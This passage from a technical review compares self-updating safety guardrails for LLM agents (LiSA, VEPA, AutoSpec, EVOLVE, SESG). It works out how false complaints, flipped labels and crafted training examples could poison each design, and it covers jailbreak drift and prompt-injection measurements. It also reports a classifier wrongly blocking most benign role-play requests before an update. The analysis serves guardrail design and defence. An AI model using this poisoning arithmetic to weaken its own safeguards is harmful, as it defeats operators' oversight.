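Even for broad policies, five supports can come from reports about different things, because a new policy's first support count includes every report from that day with the same verdict. Suppose the company receives eight reports in a day: one false complaint about the consultancy, six honest complaints about other wrongful refusals, and one report about a leak. If the model writes a policy that allows mail to the consultancy, the policy starts with seven supports and one contradiction. Its score is 0.571, so it passes immediately, even though only one report is about the consultancy.

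Merging can then count the same report more than once. If two reports lead the model to write three similar policies, each starts with two supports. Once LiSA groups them, the chosen statement has six supports and a score of 0.652. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which uses the same Beta formula to rate online traders, warns that ratings must be independent to be combined, so no rating may count twice.

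One of the paper's examples suggests this inflation happens in practice. The policy on sharing public information had 170 supports and two contradictions. If these were all separate reported mistakes, the guardrail would have misjudged more than a third of the 500 requests in a ten-day privacy test, which is unlikely given its scores. The total probably includes repeated reports, correct decisions that nobody reported, or both. A stricter design would count each report once, and only towards policies that cover it.

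### Retiring an old policy

LiSA's counts never decay, so a policy becomes harder to remove the longer it has been right. The table shows how many contradictions it takes to push a policy's score below 0.55 if it had none before, calculated exactly from the Beta distribution.

| Supporting reports | Contradictions needed to retire the policy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 |
| 50 | 28 |
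| 100 | 63 |

With 50 supports, the score is 0.555 after 27 contradictions and 0.548 after 28. If the company changes its rules and receives one report a day contradicting the old policy, LiSA keeps using that policy for four weeks. For very large counts, the number of contradictions needed to stop LiSA from using a policy approaches 82% of the number of supports.

A new policy can take effect sooner, since it needs only five clean reports. The guardrail may then see two broad policies with opposite verdicts, and its instructions give priority to policies with higher confidence. If each report supports the new policy and contradicts the old one, the old policy has the higher score until the tenth report. The language model might recognise before then that the new policy is more specific, but the counts don't show that it is more recent.

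Policies with little support have the opposite problem. After five supports, one contradiction lowers the score from 0.607 to 0.479 and takes the policy out of use. If users report only mistakes, the policy's correct decisions cannot offset the contradictions, so LiSA could soon retire even a very good policy. The base guardrail would then repeat its original mistakes until new complaints restored the policy.

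A rebuild can also erase evidence. LiSA keeps the counts a policy collected during use only if the policy's exact wording survives the rebuild. If a newer statement replaces it as the group's representative, LiSA loses the contradictions recorded against the old one, and an outdated policy could return under slightly different wording.

Old counts are a problem because the Beta model assumes that the probability of success stays fixed over time, which is not true under drift (ElSalamouny et al., 2009).

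Jøsang and Ismail addressed this with a forgetting factor. Each time new feedback arrives, the system multiplies the old counts by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, 50 supporting reports in a row count as much as about 18.5 new ones, and six contradictions would retire the policy instead of 28. A new policy would still need five clean reports before it could act. Because the counts fade only when feedback arrives, a rule against a rare attack would keep its evidence through a year without feedback. But faster forgetting also helps attackers, since six false reports could remove a correct refusal supported by 50 honest ones.

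Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to feedback from people with a good reputation, whereas LiSA treats all reports alike. Weighting would make newly created accounts less useful to an attacker, but an attacker can manufacture a reputation. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and completing honest sales first.

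## VEPA: checking each split and merge before it takes effect

Unlike LiSA, VEPA (Nguyen et al., October 2026) tests each proposed change to its rules on old cases before adopting it. These tests take little compute because ordinary software applies the rules, whereas LiSA needs a language model to interpret its policies every time.

### Events and rules

A language model called the parser first turns the raw record of the agent's activity into a typed event, which is a form with fixed fields. Each field takes its value from a list that the developers set before deployment, such as "public" or "confidential" for the sensitivity of the data. If the record does not show which value applies, the parser enters "unknown".

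A rule has a verdict and one or more tests. Each test checks either that a field's value is in a given list or that it is not, and the rule applies only if every test passes. If no rule applies, the policy abstains and another component, such as a language model judge, decides.

The software treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a rule can allow an action even when the information needed to judge it is missing. For example, a rule that allows sending any file whose sensitivity is not "confidential" also allows sending files of unknown sensitivity, unless the rule excludes "unknown" by name. VEPA's instructions to the rule-writing model include a warning about this mistake, but a rule that contains it still counts as valid.

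### From feedback to a new policy

After each round of feedback, VEPA sorts the labelled cases into failures, which the current rules got wrong or left undecided, and correct cases. A stronger language model then proposes a patch made up of five kinds of edit:

- **Add** creates a rule for a failure that no rule covers.
- **Delete** removes a rule that causes errors or duplicates others.
- **Rewrite** makes a rule's conditions broader or narrower.
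- **Split** replaces a rule that is too broad with narrower ones.
- **Merge** combines redundant rules that share a verdict.

Software checks that every rule in the patched policy uses valid fields and values, and that no two rules with opposite verdicts could match the same event. Since each test concerns a single field, the software can compare two rules field by field. They overlap if, for every field, at least one value satisfies both. This comparison covers every event the form can describe, including events that have never happened. If the software finds a conflict, it rejects the patch and gives the model an example event on which the rules disagree.

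VEPA may keep a patch even if it causes a regression. It gives each surviving candidate two macro-F1 scores, one on the failures and one on the correct cases. It drops a candidate if another scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier. VEPA starts the next proposal from a frontier candidate, favouring those whose decisions differ most from the rest. After up to 30 proposals, it adopts the candidate whose lower of the two scores is highest.

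VEPA compares candidates by rates, so it can accept many regressions to repair a few more failures. Suppose there are 20 failures and 1,000 correct cases, with verdicts and errors balanced so that F1 equals the share decided correctly. Candidate A repairs 12 failures and preserves 990 correct cases, for scores of 0.60 and 0.99. Candidate B repairs 18 and preserves 910, for scores of 0.90 and 0.91. VEPA adopts B, which repairs six more failures than A but breaks 80 more correct cases.

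### Splitting the confidential-file rule

Suppose the rule against sending confidential files outside the company has 400 correct refusals, none of them involving the audit firm. It has also wrongly refused two emails to the auditors, and somebody has reported both. If no other rule is relevant, the model's possible proposals compare as follows:

| Proposed change | Conflict? | Failures repaired | Correct cases preserved |
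|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission for the audit firm | Yes, so rejected | – | – |
| Delete the refusal | No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 400 |
| Replace the refusal with a permission | No | 2 of 2 | 0 of 400 |
| Narrow the refusal to exclude the audit firm | No | 0 of 2 | 400 of 400 |
| Split it into a narrower refusal and a permission | No | 2 of 2 | 400 of 400 |

Deleting or narrowing the refusal does not repair any failures, because VEPA counts an abstention as a failure. The split scores best on both measures, so VEPA adopts it.

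In a larger rulebase, the permission also could not overlap with any other refusal. It would conflict with a rule that refuses any unauthorised action, for example, because someone could try to send the auditors a confidential file without authorisation. The model would then have to add an authorisation test to the permission. This is stricter than LiSA, where a narrow exception can override a broader rule even if nobody has checked how the two interact.

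### Which rules may act

Passing these checks makes a rule part of the verified policy, but the rule cannot decide anything until it also passes an evidence gate. Like Kim and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues base the gate on a Beta distribution, here for the rule's error rate. After s supporting and c contradicting cases, the error rate has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + s) distribution, and the rule becomes active if the median is at most 5%. Without contradictions, the median is

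1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1))

so a rule needs 13 supporting cases. It needs about 32 with one contradiction and 51 with two, and each further contradiction adds about 19.

A new or edited rule restarts from the prior without inheriting any counts, and the software scores it on every stored case that meets its new conditions. The narrower refusal therefore keeps all 400 supporting cases and stays active. The permission has only two supporting cases, which gives a median error rate of 20.6%, so it stays inactive.

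However, the narrower refusal takes effect immediately. Until the permission has 13 supporting cases, no active rule covers confidential mail to the auditors, and the fallback judge decides. That may help the auditors, but two false complaints about the consultancy could likewise replace a firm refusal with a language model's opinion. Earlier correct refusals of mail to the consultancy would count as regressions, but a handful of them among hundreds of correct cases would barely lower the score, so VEPA might still adopt the split.

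The permission could also stay inactive indefinitely if the company relies on complaints. Once the judge starts allowing the auditors' mail, nobody has a reason to complain, and the count stays at two. The experiments avoided this problem by revealing labels for correct decisions too.

The gate is less strict than its 5% limit suggests. With 13 supporting cases and no contradictions, there is still a 49% probability under the model that the true error rate is above 5%. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 58 supporting cases. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the active policy would grow faster when labels are scarce.

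The count also includes cases that the language model saw when it wrote the rule, and a model with 30 attempts can often find conditions that fit 13 known cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule is created. In the example, this would remove the 400 cases behind the narrower refusal and leave it inactive until 13 new ones arrived. They also suggest setting aside some past cases for scoring, which would avoid most of that delay.

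### Losses that the checks can miss

The regression check scores the whole verified policy, including inactive rules, so it can miss losses that the gate causes. Suppose an active refusal has 36 supporting cases and one contradiction. The model splits it into a permission for the exception and two narrower refusals, which cover 24 and 12 of the old cases. The check finds no regressions, but the refusal with 12 cases is one short of the threshold and stays inactive. Requests in its scope that the original refusal blocked now go to the fallback judge.

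Merging carries the opposite risk, because it can activate a rule that goes beyond its evidence. Suppose one refusal rule covers sending confidential files by email, and another covers sharing personal data by link. Each has seven supporting cases, so neither is active. Merging them produces a rule with 14 cases, which is enough to activate it, that refuses confidential or personal data sent by email or link. This rule also covers confidential files shared by link and personal data sent by email, which no stored case supports. The conflict check would flag the merge only if a permission already covered one of those combinations. However, VEPA counts each case only once, whereas LiSA's merges can count the same report several times.

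Old cases can delay a legitimate change. VEPA stores every labelled case and has no procedure for expiring one whose label has become wrong. Suppose 20 of the 400 old refusals concerned the same audit firm before it was appointed. They would now count as both regressions and contradictions of the permission, which would need about 393 supporting cases instead of 13. At one labelled email to the auditors a day, collecting those would take more than a year.

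The old refusal rule would become inactive much sooner. With 400 supporting cases, it takes only 21 contradictions, so the strict error limit avoids LiSA's slow retirement of well-supported policies. The guardrail would then lose its rule for refusing the auditors' mail long before it had a rule to allow it. If VEPA had not split the refusal rule by then, the guardrail would also lose its rule against sending confidential files to everyone else.

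Drift can also introduce something the form cannot describe. For example, a firm appointed after deployment may not be on the list of recipients. The model could then use another field, such as purpose, but a permission for "purpose is audit" would also cover anyone posing as an auditor. Otherwise, someone has to extend the form, because VEPA cannot.

### Results

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on the safety and security parts of the ASSEBench benchmark and on ATBench, which covers tool-use failures. Every method started with an empty memory and updated it after each round. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite parsed the events and acted as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the edits.

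The main test combined all three benchmarks. The table shows each method's final F1 score and the share of its initially correct decisions that it later got wrong. RIPPER, a 1995 method, learns a set of rules from stored examples, and the experimenters retrained it after every round.

| Method | F1, correct labels | F1, 10% of labels flipped | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.8% |
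| LiSA | 0.80 | 0.76 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | – | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 0.77 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding tree | 0.76 | – | 6.6% |

The F1 scores cover only events that VEPA's active rules classified. On the separate benchmarks, those rules covered about 80% of events in ASSEBench-Safety, 89% in ASSEBench-Security and 88% in ATBench by the final round. All methods were scored on the same events, but VEPA's rules determined which events counted, and each of those rules had already matched past labels well. VEPA also came first in a fairer test that included all events and used a language model to judge those that no active rule covered.

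The benchmarks were too small to test the Hoeffding tree well. The three together contain 3,293 cases, so with half the labels revealed, the tree learned from at most about 1,650, and a single clear split can require 806. When the experimenters revealed only 5% of labels, or about 165, the tree scored 0.62 and VEPA 0.79. VEPA benefits from a language model that already contains considerable information about safety, while the tree has only the counts. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the paper on the Extremely Fast Decision Tree for this baseline, so it is unclear which version they ran.

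#### Noisy and targeted labels

VEPA leads when some labels are flipped, but it may also cover fewer events. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule appears to be wrong in about 10% of cases, twice the gate's limit. A perfect rule with 100 labelled cases would have only about a 2% chance of being active under the published formula. The gate is therefore likely to switch off many good rules as evidence accumulates, unless the search narrows them to exclude the mislabelled cases. The reported F1 would not show this loss, because it leaves out events that no active rule covers.

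In another test, 10% of the revealed labels were false, and all the false labels concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. VEPA still improved from 0.68 to 0.83 over the stream. The best competitor, probably one of the two classical rule learners, reached 0.81, ahead of both LiSA and AGrail. VEPA's lead over simpler methods was therefore probably only 0.02.

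The attack was also fairly weak. It flipped labels within one category, whereas a real attacker could choose cases that cause a particular split. The overall score is an average over all kinds of risk, so a guardrail could let many prompt injections through and still score well.

#### Removing one part at a time

For the ablation study, Nguyen and colleagues scored the rules on the whole mixed stream and counted every abstention as an error. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier, by 0.04 when a search that kept only the newest candidate replaced the Pareto search, and by 0.03 without the evidence gate.

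The small drop in score from removing the gate understates the gate's value. Without it, more rules are active and fewer events go undecided, which should raise the score under this method of counting. The score fell anyway, so the extra rules must have made enough mistakes to outweigh the gain in coverage.

#### A stream with almost no drift

Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the cases in the mixed stream, which they describe as a test of shifting risks, before dividing them into ten rounds of about 330. Each round was therefore a random sample of the same mixture. ASSEBench-Safety supplies 45% of the cases, and its share would typically vary by only two or three percentage points across rounds. The correct verdicts did not change either. The test shows that VEPA can learn rules for a varied set of risks, but not how it responds when the mix changes or an old verdict becomes wrong.

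The longer streams do not fill this gap, because Nguyen and colleagues built them the same way. Over 30 rounds, VEPA scored 0.85 (standard deviation 0.07 between runs) and LiSA scored 0.81 (standard deviation 0.06).

### Where the guarantee begins

VEPA guarantees that its active rules are valid and never give opposite verdicts on the same typed event. Given the same event and rules, it always returns the same decision. This remains true under drift and poisoning because every new policy must pass the same checks. But the guarantee applies only after the parser has produced the typed event.

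An employee may therefore still get a confidential file past the guardrail by marking it as public. If the parser records the file as public, the refusal does not apply, however much evidence supports it. A parsing error can also distort later updates, because VEPA stores the misparsed event and uses it to score future rules.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the parser can make mistakes and that attackers may influence it, but they do not report its error rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none with an error rate below 10% for translating open-ended tasks into formal logic while preserving their meaning. VEPA's parser may do better because it chooses values for a fixed form, which is easier.

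The benchmarks also gave the parser an advantage that it would not have in use. *ATBench* (2026) labels each completed agent run as safe or unsafe but does not label individual steps. VEPA instructs the parser to read the whole record and pick the one event that determined whether the run was safe. A guardrail that has to stop an action in advance cannot use later steps to identify that event.

Even with perfect parsing, consistent rules can be wrong. For example, a policy that refuses every request, including safe ones, has no conflicts. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based guardrail, warns that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still lead to a wrong decision.

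*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often such problems arise when a language model turns written policies into rules for tool calls. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. These rules named real tools but could not work. One rule blocked every tool, including those needed to log in, until the customer had logged in. VEPA's conflict check would accept a rule like this unless another rule explicitly allowed the login tools.

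Another rule passed all the structural checks in Yu and colleagues' system but blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. They found the fault by replaying recorded runs. VEPA's regression check works similarly, so it could catch such a rule if the stored cases include the legitimate calls that the rule would block.

### AutoSpec: keeping an edit if the score improves

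*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) relies on replay alone. It starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The guardrail treats a trace as unsafe if any rule matches a step, and otherwise allows it. Because the rules only forbid, they cannot conflict, and the auditors need only an exception to the refusal, with no separate permission.

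Each round of revision has four steps:

1. AutoSpec runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the false alarms and missed harms.
2. Inductive logic programming, a method that looks for short logical descriptions of examples, finds properties that separate the missed harms from the false alarms.
3. AutoSpec uses these properties to build candidate edits. It can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
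4. It scores the candidates on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if the score rises. F1 comes first, with precision and simplicity as tie-breakers.

The process stops when F1 reaches a target, which was 0.95 in the experiments, or when no candidate improves the score. In the company example, a rule with 400 correct refusals, no missed harms and two false alarms has an F1 of 0.998. AutoSpec would not change it until 43 of the auditors' emails had bounced and F1 fell below 0.95.

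Below the target, AutoSpec has the opposite weakness because it requires no minimum amount of evidence. An exception raises the score if it removes one false alarm and causes no missed harm. If none of the labelled harmful traces involved the consultancy, one false complaint about it could therefore be enough for AutoSpec to add an exception.

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The experts' rules were too strict for code and too lenient for robots. AutoSpec raised F1 from 0.698 to 0.980 for code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for robots. False alarms for code fell from 31 to 2, and missed harms for robots fell from 35 to 3.

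Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out traces, but the robot results include all 52 unsafe traces in that dataset. A better guide to new cases is a separate test in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the other 30%. It scored 0.957 for code, on roughly 57 traces, and 0.842 for robots, on roughly 30. Ma and colleagues divided the tasks at random, so this test did not include drift either.

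A higher score on known traces is not enough to justify an edit, because the edited rules can do worse on new ones. A version of AutoSpec without inductive logic programming still accepted only edits that improved the score on its own labelled traces. On held-out code traces, its revised rules scored 0.480, compared with 0.698 for the experts' unedited rules. The revised rules raised no false alarms but missed 26 of the 38 unsafe traces.

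### EVOLVE: auditing guardrail tools

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents EVOLVE, which stores its protections as short Python programs called tools. Each tool reads the user's request and the agent's proposed action and returns "true" if it detects a risk.

When a risk seems to need a tool, EVOLVE has a language model write one. It then looks for a similar tool in the library and merges the two, in SafeHarbor's sense of folding something new into an existing entry. EVOLVE runs the tool in an isolated environment, and the same language model, now instructed to act as an auditor, checks the code for ten common security weaknesses, such as letting an attacker inject commands or writing sensitive data to a log. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs and rechecks it up to three times. EVOLVE discards tools that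 still fail.

Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks with four language models. It had the highest F1 score in all 12 combinations, ranging from 0.87 to 0.92. The audits were necessary because, on average, more than 20% of new tools had a security weakness, even though the instructions had listed the weaknesses to avoid. For programming tasks with the model DeepSeek, the share of tools with a weakness fell from 44.8% before the audit to 8.2% afterwards.

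The auditor's own verdicts would be weak evidence of this improvement, so Yang and colleagues also asked four security researchers to inspect samples without seeing those verdicts. Across the three benchmarks, the researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools (24%) before repair and 26 of 360 (7%) afterwards. They agreed with the auditor on at least 90% of the tools in each sample.

The evidence that the tools improve decisions is less independent. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a frozen library, which raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 78.2%, mostly by reducing false alarms. But they tested it on the same 252 cases EVOLVE had used to build the library, so the test does not show how well the tools work on new requests.

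EVOLVE's update procedure takes no labels from users, so their complaints can neither poison it directly nor correct its mistakes. If a tool wrongly blocks the auditors' mail, the procedure has no way to detect the error. An attacker could still influence the library through requests, because a request can prompt EVOLVE to write a new tool or change an old one.

The audit checks one tool at a time for errors and security weaknesses. It does not check whether two tools disagree or whether a revised tool still catches what the old one caught. One of the paper's examples of an improved tool contains a regression. The original version flags the command `less secret.txt`, which displays a file. The revised version reports no risk unless the request contains a listed word such as "read", "open" or "cat", and the list omits "less". Running both versions on a few stored commands, as VEPA does with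 its rules, would have exposed the difference.

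## SESG: updating a guardrail on live traffic

SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) has run on live customer traffic since April 2026, as the main way the security company Sangfor updates its commercial guardrail. The published results for SafeHarbor, LiSA and VEPA all come from benchmarks. Instead of editing rules, SESG retrains a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that labels a request, with or without the reply, as harmful or benign. Ming and colleagues, who described the system in August 2026, still had to decide, as VEPA's designers did, how much evidence should trigger an update and what tests a new version must pass before release. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the first author did the work as an intern there.

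### What starts an update

An update starts when Sangfor's security team confirms one of two kinds of failure. The first is a new jailbreak technique, which disguises a harmful request, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. The team collects these techniques from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and forums. The second is a harmful topic missing from the training data, such as gambling coaching. Customers report most of these topics, but SESG also searches for them.

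The search gives each conversation x a novelty score. SESG converts the text into an embedding φ(x), finds the ten most similar training examples x′, and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

SESG compares each training example with the rest and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the resulting scores. It recalculates the threshold after every update, so a topic stops counting as new once the classifier has trained on it.

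About 1% of ordinary traffic would exceed this threshold even if nothing had changed. At 100,000 conversations a day, that is 1,000 false candidates. SESG therefore groups similar candidates and sends only groups of at least 30 to the security team. The team decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

The classifier's own confidence would be a poor substitute for the novelty score. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors on several kinds of attack without adjusting their thresholds. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, and the detectors classified the missed attacks as safe with almost complete confidence.

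Like other detectors that monitor only the requests, the novelty score can find only virtual drift. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the score found or how many groups the team rejected, so the score's practical value is unclear.

### Training on the classifier's mistakes

The team gives SESG a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign. When the threat is a new topic, the benign half covers the same topic. In one gambling pair, the harmful example is a question about which staking system is more scientific for a dice game, and the benign one is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Because both halves share a topic, the classifier has to learn the difference in intent.

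The deployed classifier runs on each new example eight times. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong at least once or if the classifier's average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps every hard example. For the label the classifier handles better, SESG also adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones, and for the other label it adds a quarter as many.

Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with alternatives for the gambling threat:

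| Training data for the new threat | Examples | Harmful cases caught | Benign cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Everything | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Proportions of easy examples reversed | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| SESG's mixture | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Training on SESG's mixture led to only nine fewer errors on 756 test cases than training on the full set, and the two were practically equal on role-play attacks, so the mixture's main benefit is that it requires less training data. The poor result from training on hard examples alone is more informative, because LiSA's memory also contains only the guardrail's mistakes. Both may need examples they already handle correctly, although a classifier and a memory of policies learn differently.

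### The test before release

SESG trains each new version from the original base model, using the data it kept from every round so far. It then measures F1 on the new threat and the largest fall in F1 on any earlier one.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate the data again |
| F1 of at least 95, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Correct the model with reinforcement learning and retest |

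After a second failure, the threat goes to the security team. The old version stays in service throughout, so a failed update causes a delay but not the sudden loss of accuracy that can occur when EFDT replaces a subtree.

The five-point limit is fairly loose. The classical Chinese test set has 1,039 harmful cases. If all of a classifier's errors on it were missed harms, a drop in F1 from 96 to 91 would mean about 90 more missed cases. The limit also applies to each update separately, so small losses could accumulate over several versions.

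SESG makes this decision from stored cases. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes adding a trial on live traffic. The new model first handles only a share of requests, then all of them while the old model runs in the background for comparison. If the new model fails at either stage, the old one takes over again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws on the deployment of another safety classifier, recommends regular attacks by human testers as well, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to them.

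### Six updates and 15 threats

Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six threats, one for each version from v1 to v6. The table shows F1 scores.

| Threat | v0 | First version trained on it | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
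| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as equations | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The early gains lasted, so the losses that the release test permits did not accumulate. Average F1 on six public benchmarks of general screening also rose, from 85.3 to 86.8, and only one benchmark ended lower, by 0.2 points. Repeating all six updates on three other base models produced a similar pattern.

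The role-play update mainly corrected false refusals. The original classifier already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked 66.9% of benign ones. The update reduced that to 1.7%.

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have used the same test sets to decide whether each version was ready for release. Three sets of attacks that they reproduced from other papers provide a better check. Version v6 had F1 scores between 92.4 and 97.1 on these sets. They contain no benign cases, so the F1 of 92.4 means that v6 caught about 86% of the attacks in that set. The original version caught about 56% of them.

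Over two months, SESG produced updates that passed Sangfor's release test for 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, and the security team took over after two failed attempts.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The measurement starts when the team begins to confirm a threat, so it excludes the time spent noticing the threat and collecting examples. Sangfor has released the test sets, so outsiders can check the classification results but not the times or the count of 14.

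### How fast attack traffic drifts

Whether a guardrail needs updates within a day depends on how quickly attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and froze it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

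They also compared detectors with the threshold set so that 0.1% of benign requests raised a false alarm. The frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, and one retrained every week caught 99.7%. Surprisingly, the retrained detector did equally well whether they retrained it on human labels or on its own predictions.

The detector learned successfully from its own predictions only because the changes were gradual and it started with enough data. With one week of initial labels and monthly retraining, the self-trained detector was no better than the frozen one. The standard self-trained detector also caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its data.

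The dataset probably understates how fast a determined attacker can adapt. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks are repeated samples from 76 prompts on a public website, drawn according to users' votes. The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector and that the right label for a request never changes, so it covers only virtual drift.

Malware detectors deteriorate in a similar way. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a detector trained on three months of data and then frozen caught 96.2% of malware in the last two months of the test, compared with 99.5% for one retrained monthly. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The frozen detector's false-alarm rate also rose, reaching 0.62% in one month at a threshold meant to give 0.1%.

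Comparable measurements from 2026 are scarce. Google searched a public archive of billions of web pages for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems and found that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most were simple experiments or pranks, so the increase is evidence of more attacks but not of new techniques.

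### What human confirmation prevents

Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update partly because they believe this makes the system hard to poison. They did not test this, but the design removes the most direct way to poison it. In LiSA, a false report adds to a policy's support, whereas in SESG it only draws attention to a possible threat, and the security team can look for evidence beyond the reports. If a guardrail for company email worked this way, a dozen false complaints about the consultancy would fail as soon as a reviewer asked to see the contract.

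The 30-case minimum adds little protection of its own. It filters out isolated odd cases, but it counts conversations rather than people, so one account could supply all 30. An attacker could also create false groups to take up the reviewers' time.

Reviewers are much better at recognising wrong labels than harmful selections of correctly labelled examples. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with changed labels, although they still missed many. When the attack altered the images slightly and left the labels correct, people did about as well as chance. In *SAGE* (2026), 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the images poisoned this way. Reading a text is easier than spotting a tiny change to an image, but if an attacker sends genuine harmful requests chosen to mislead the classifier, all their labels will be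 correct.

A few such examples can have a large effect when a system multiplies them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a similar system, which expands new attacks into synthetic training data. Poisoning 1% of the training set with about 18 crafted examples badly misled the system. An automated check of the incoming examples missed about 10% of the poisoned ones. SESG's benign examples on the same topic may offer some protection, because an irrelevant detail that appears in both harmful and benign examples cannot help the classifier tell them apart. Nobody has tested whether this works against a deliberate attack.

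SESG's release test would not reliably catch a reviewer's mistake. If the team wrongly confirmed a harmless topic as harmful, SESG would turn the 30 examples into about 4,000. If the test set followed the team's description, the new version would then score well for blocking the topic. The test on earlier threats would expose the mistake only if those threats overlapped with the topic. Later versions would train on the bad examples until somebody removed them. Retraining from the base model after their removal would eliminate their influence.

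### What the wait costs

Waiting for 30 cases can take much longer than the update itself. Suppose a guardrail screens 10,000 conversations a day, one of which concerns a new harmful topic. Even if the novelty score flags every such conversation, the group takes 30 days to reach the minimum, and the guardrail may have allowed all 30. If the score flags only half of them, the wait doubles. A customer's complaint can alert the team sooner, but the team still needs 30 examples to start an update.

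At the average rate Piet and colleagues measured, a month's delay would raise the miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth accepting to keep poisoned data out. But if attackers suddenly adopt a new technique, like the automated attacks that their detector mostly missed, the same delay could let nearly every attempt through.

Removing the reviewer would shorten the wait but require more trust in the data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that updates itself weekly or monthly from jailbreak datasets and new research papers, without human intervention. An attacker could then try to poison one of those sources instead of deceiving a reviewer.

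Another option is to test suspicious requests directly. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that replaces the harmful question in a suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. It provides evidence from the first case and does not depend on anyone's report, but it cannot show whether a company has authorised its auditors to receive a file.

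The later study *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a monitor that signals when incoming attacks no longer resemble known ones. The operator can then send requests for closer examination while people decide whether to update the guardrail.

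## How fast each design adapts, and how few false reports mislead it

SESG's reviewers can ask to see a contract before the guardrail changes, while most of the other designs can use only the cases they receive. The table compares what each design needs. Numbers that depend on history are calculated for the earlier refusal rule with 400 correct cases.

| Design | What triggers a change | Cases to create a rule | Cases to retire a rule | Replays old cases? | Can undo a change? |
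|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeHarbor | Any example labelled harmful | 1 | No step retires rules | No | No |
| Hoeffding tree | One field's lead exceeds ε, or the tie deadline passes | 9, or up to 3,220 in a tie | Splits are permanent | No | No |
| EFDT | A field beats no split, or a rival beats the current field | 9 | No fixed number | No | Only by relearning |
| HAT | A detector at a node signals drift | As in a Hoeffding tree | About 133 to start a replacement | No, compares branches on new cases | Until the new branch takes over |
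| LiSA | Daily rebuild after reported mistakes | 5, or 1 of each verdict for local rules | 1 after 5 supports, 28 after 50 | No | Partly, because it keeps original statements |
| VEPA | A reported failure | 13 | 1 after 13 supports, 21 after 400 | Yes | Partly, because inactive rules can return |
| SESG | Reviewers confirm a threat | 30 | People must remove the examples | Yes | Yes, by retraining without them |

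In LiSA and VEPA, removing a young rule takes far fewer false reports than creating one. In VEPA, each contradiction raises the number of supporting cases a rule needs by about 19. If honest employees file three reports a day, they supply only 18 in six days, so one false report every six days would keep the auditors' permission inactive nearly all the time.

### One true change and one false one

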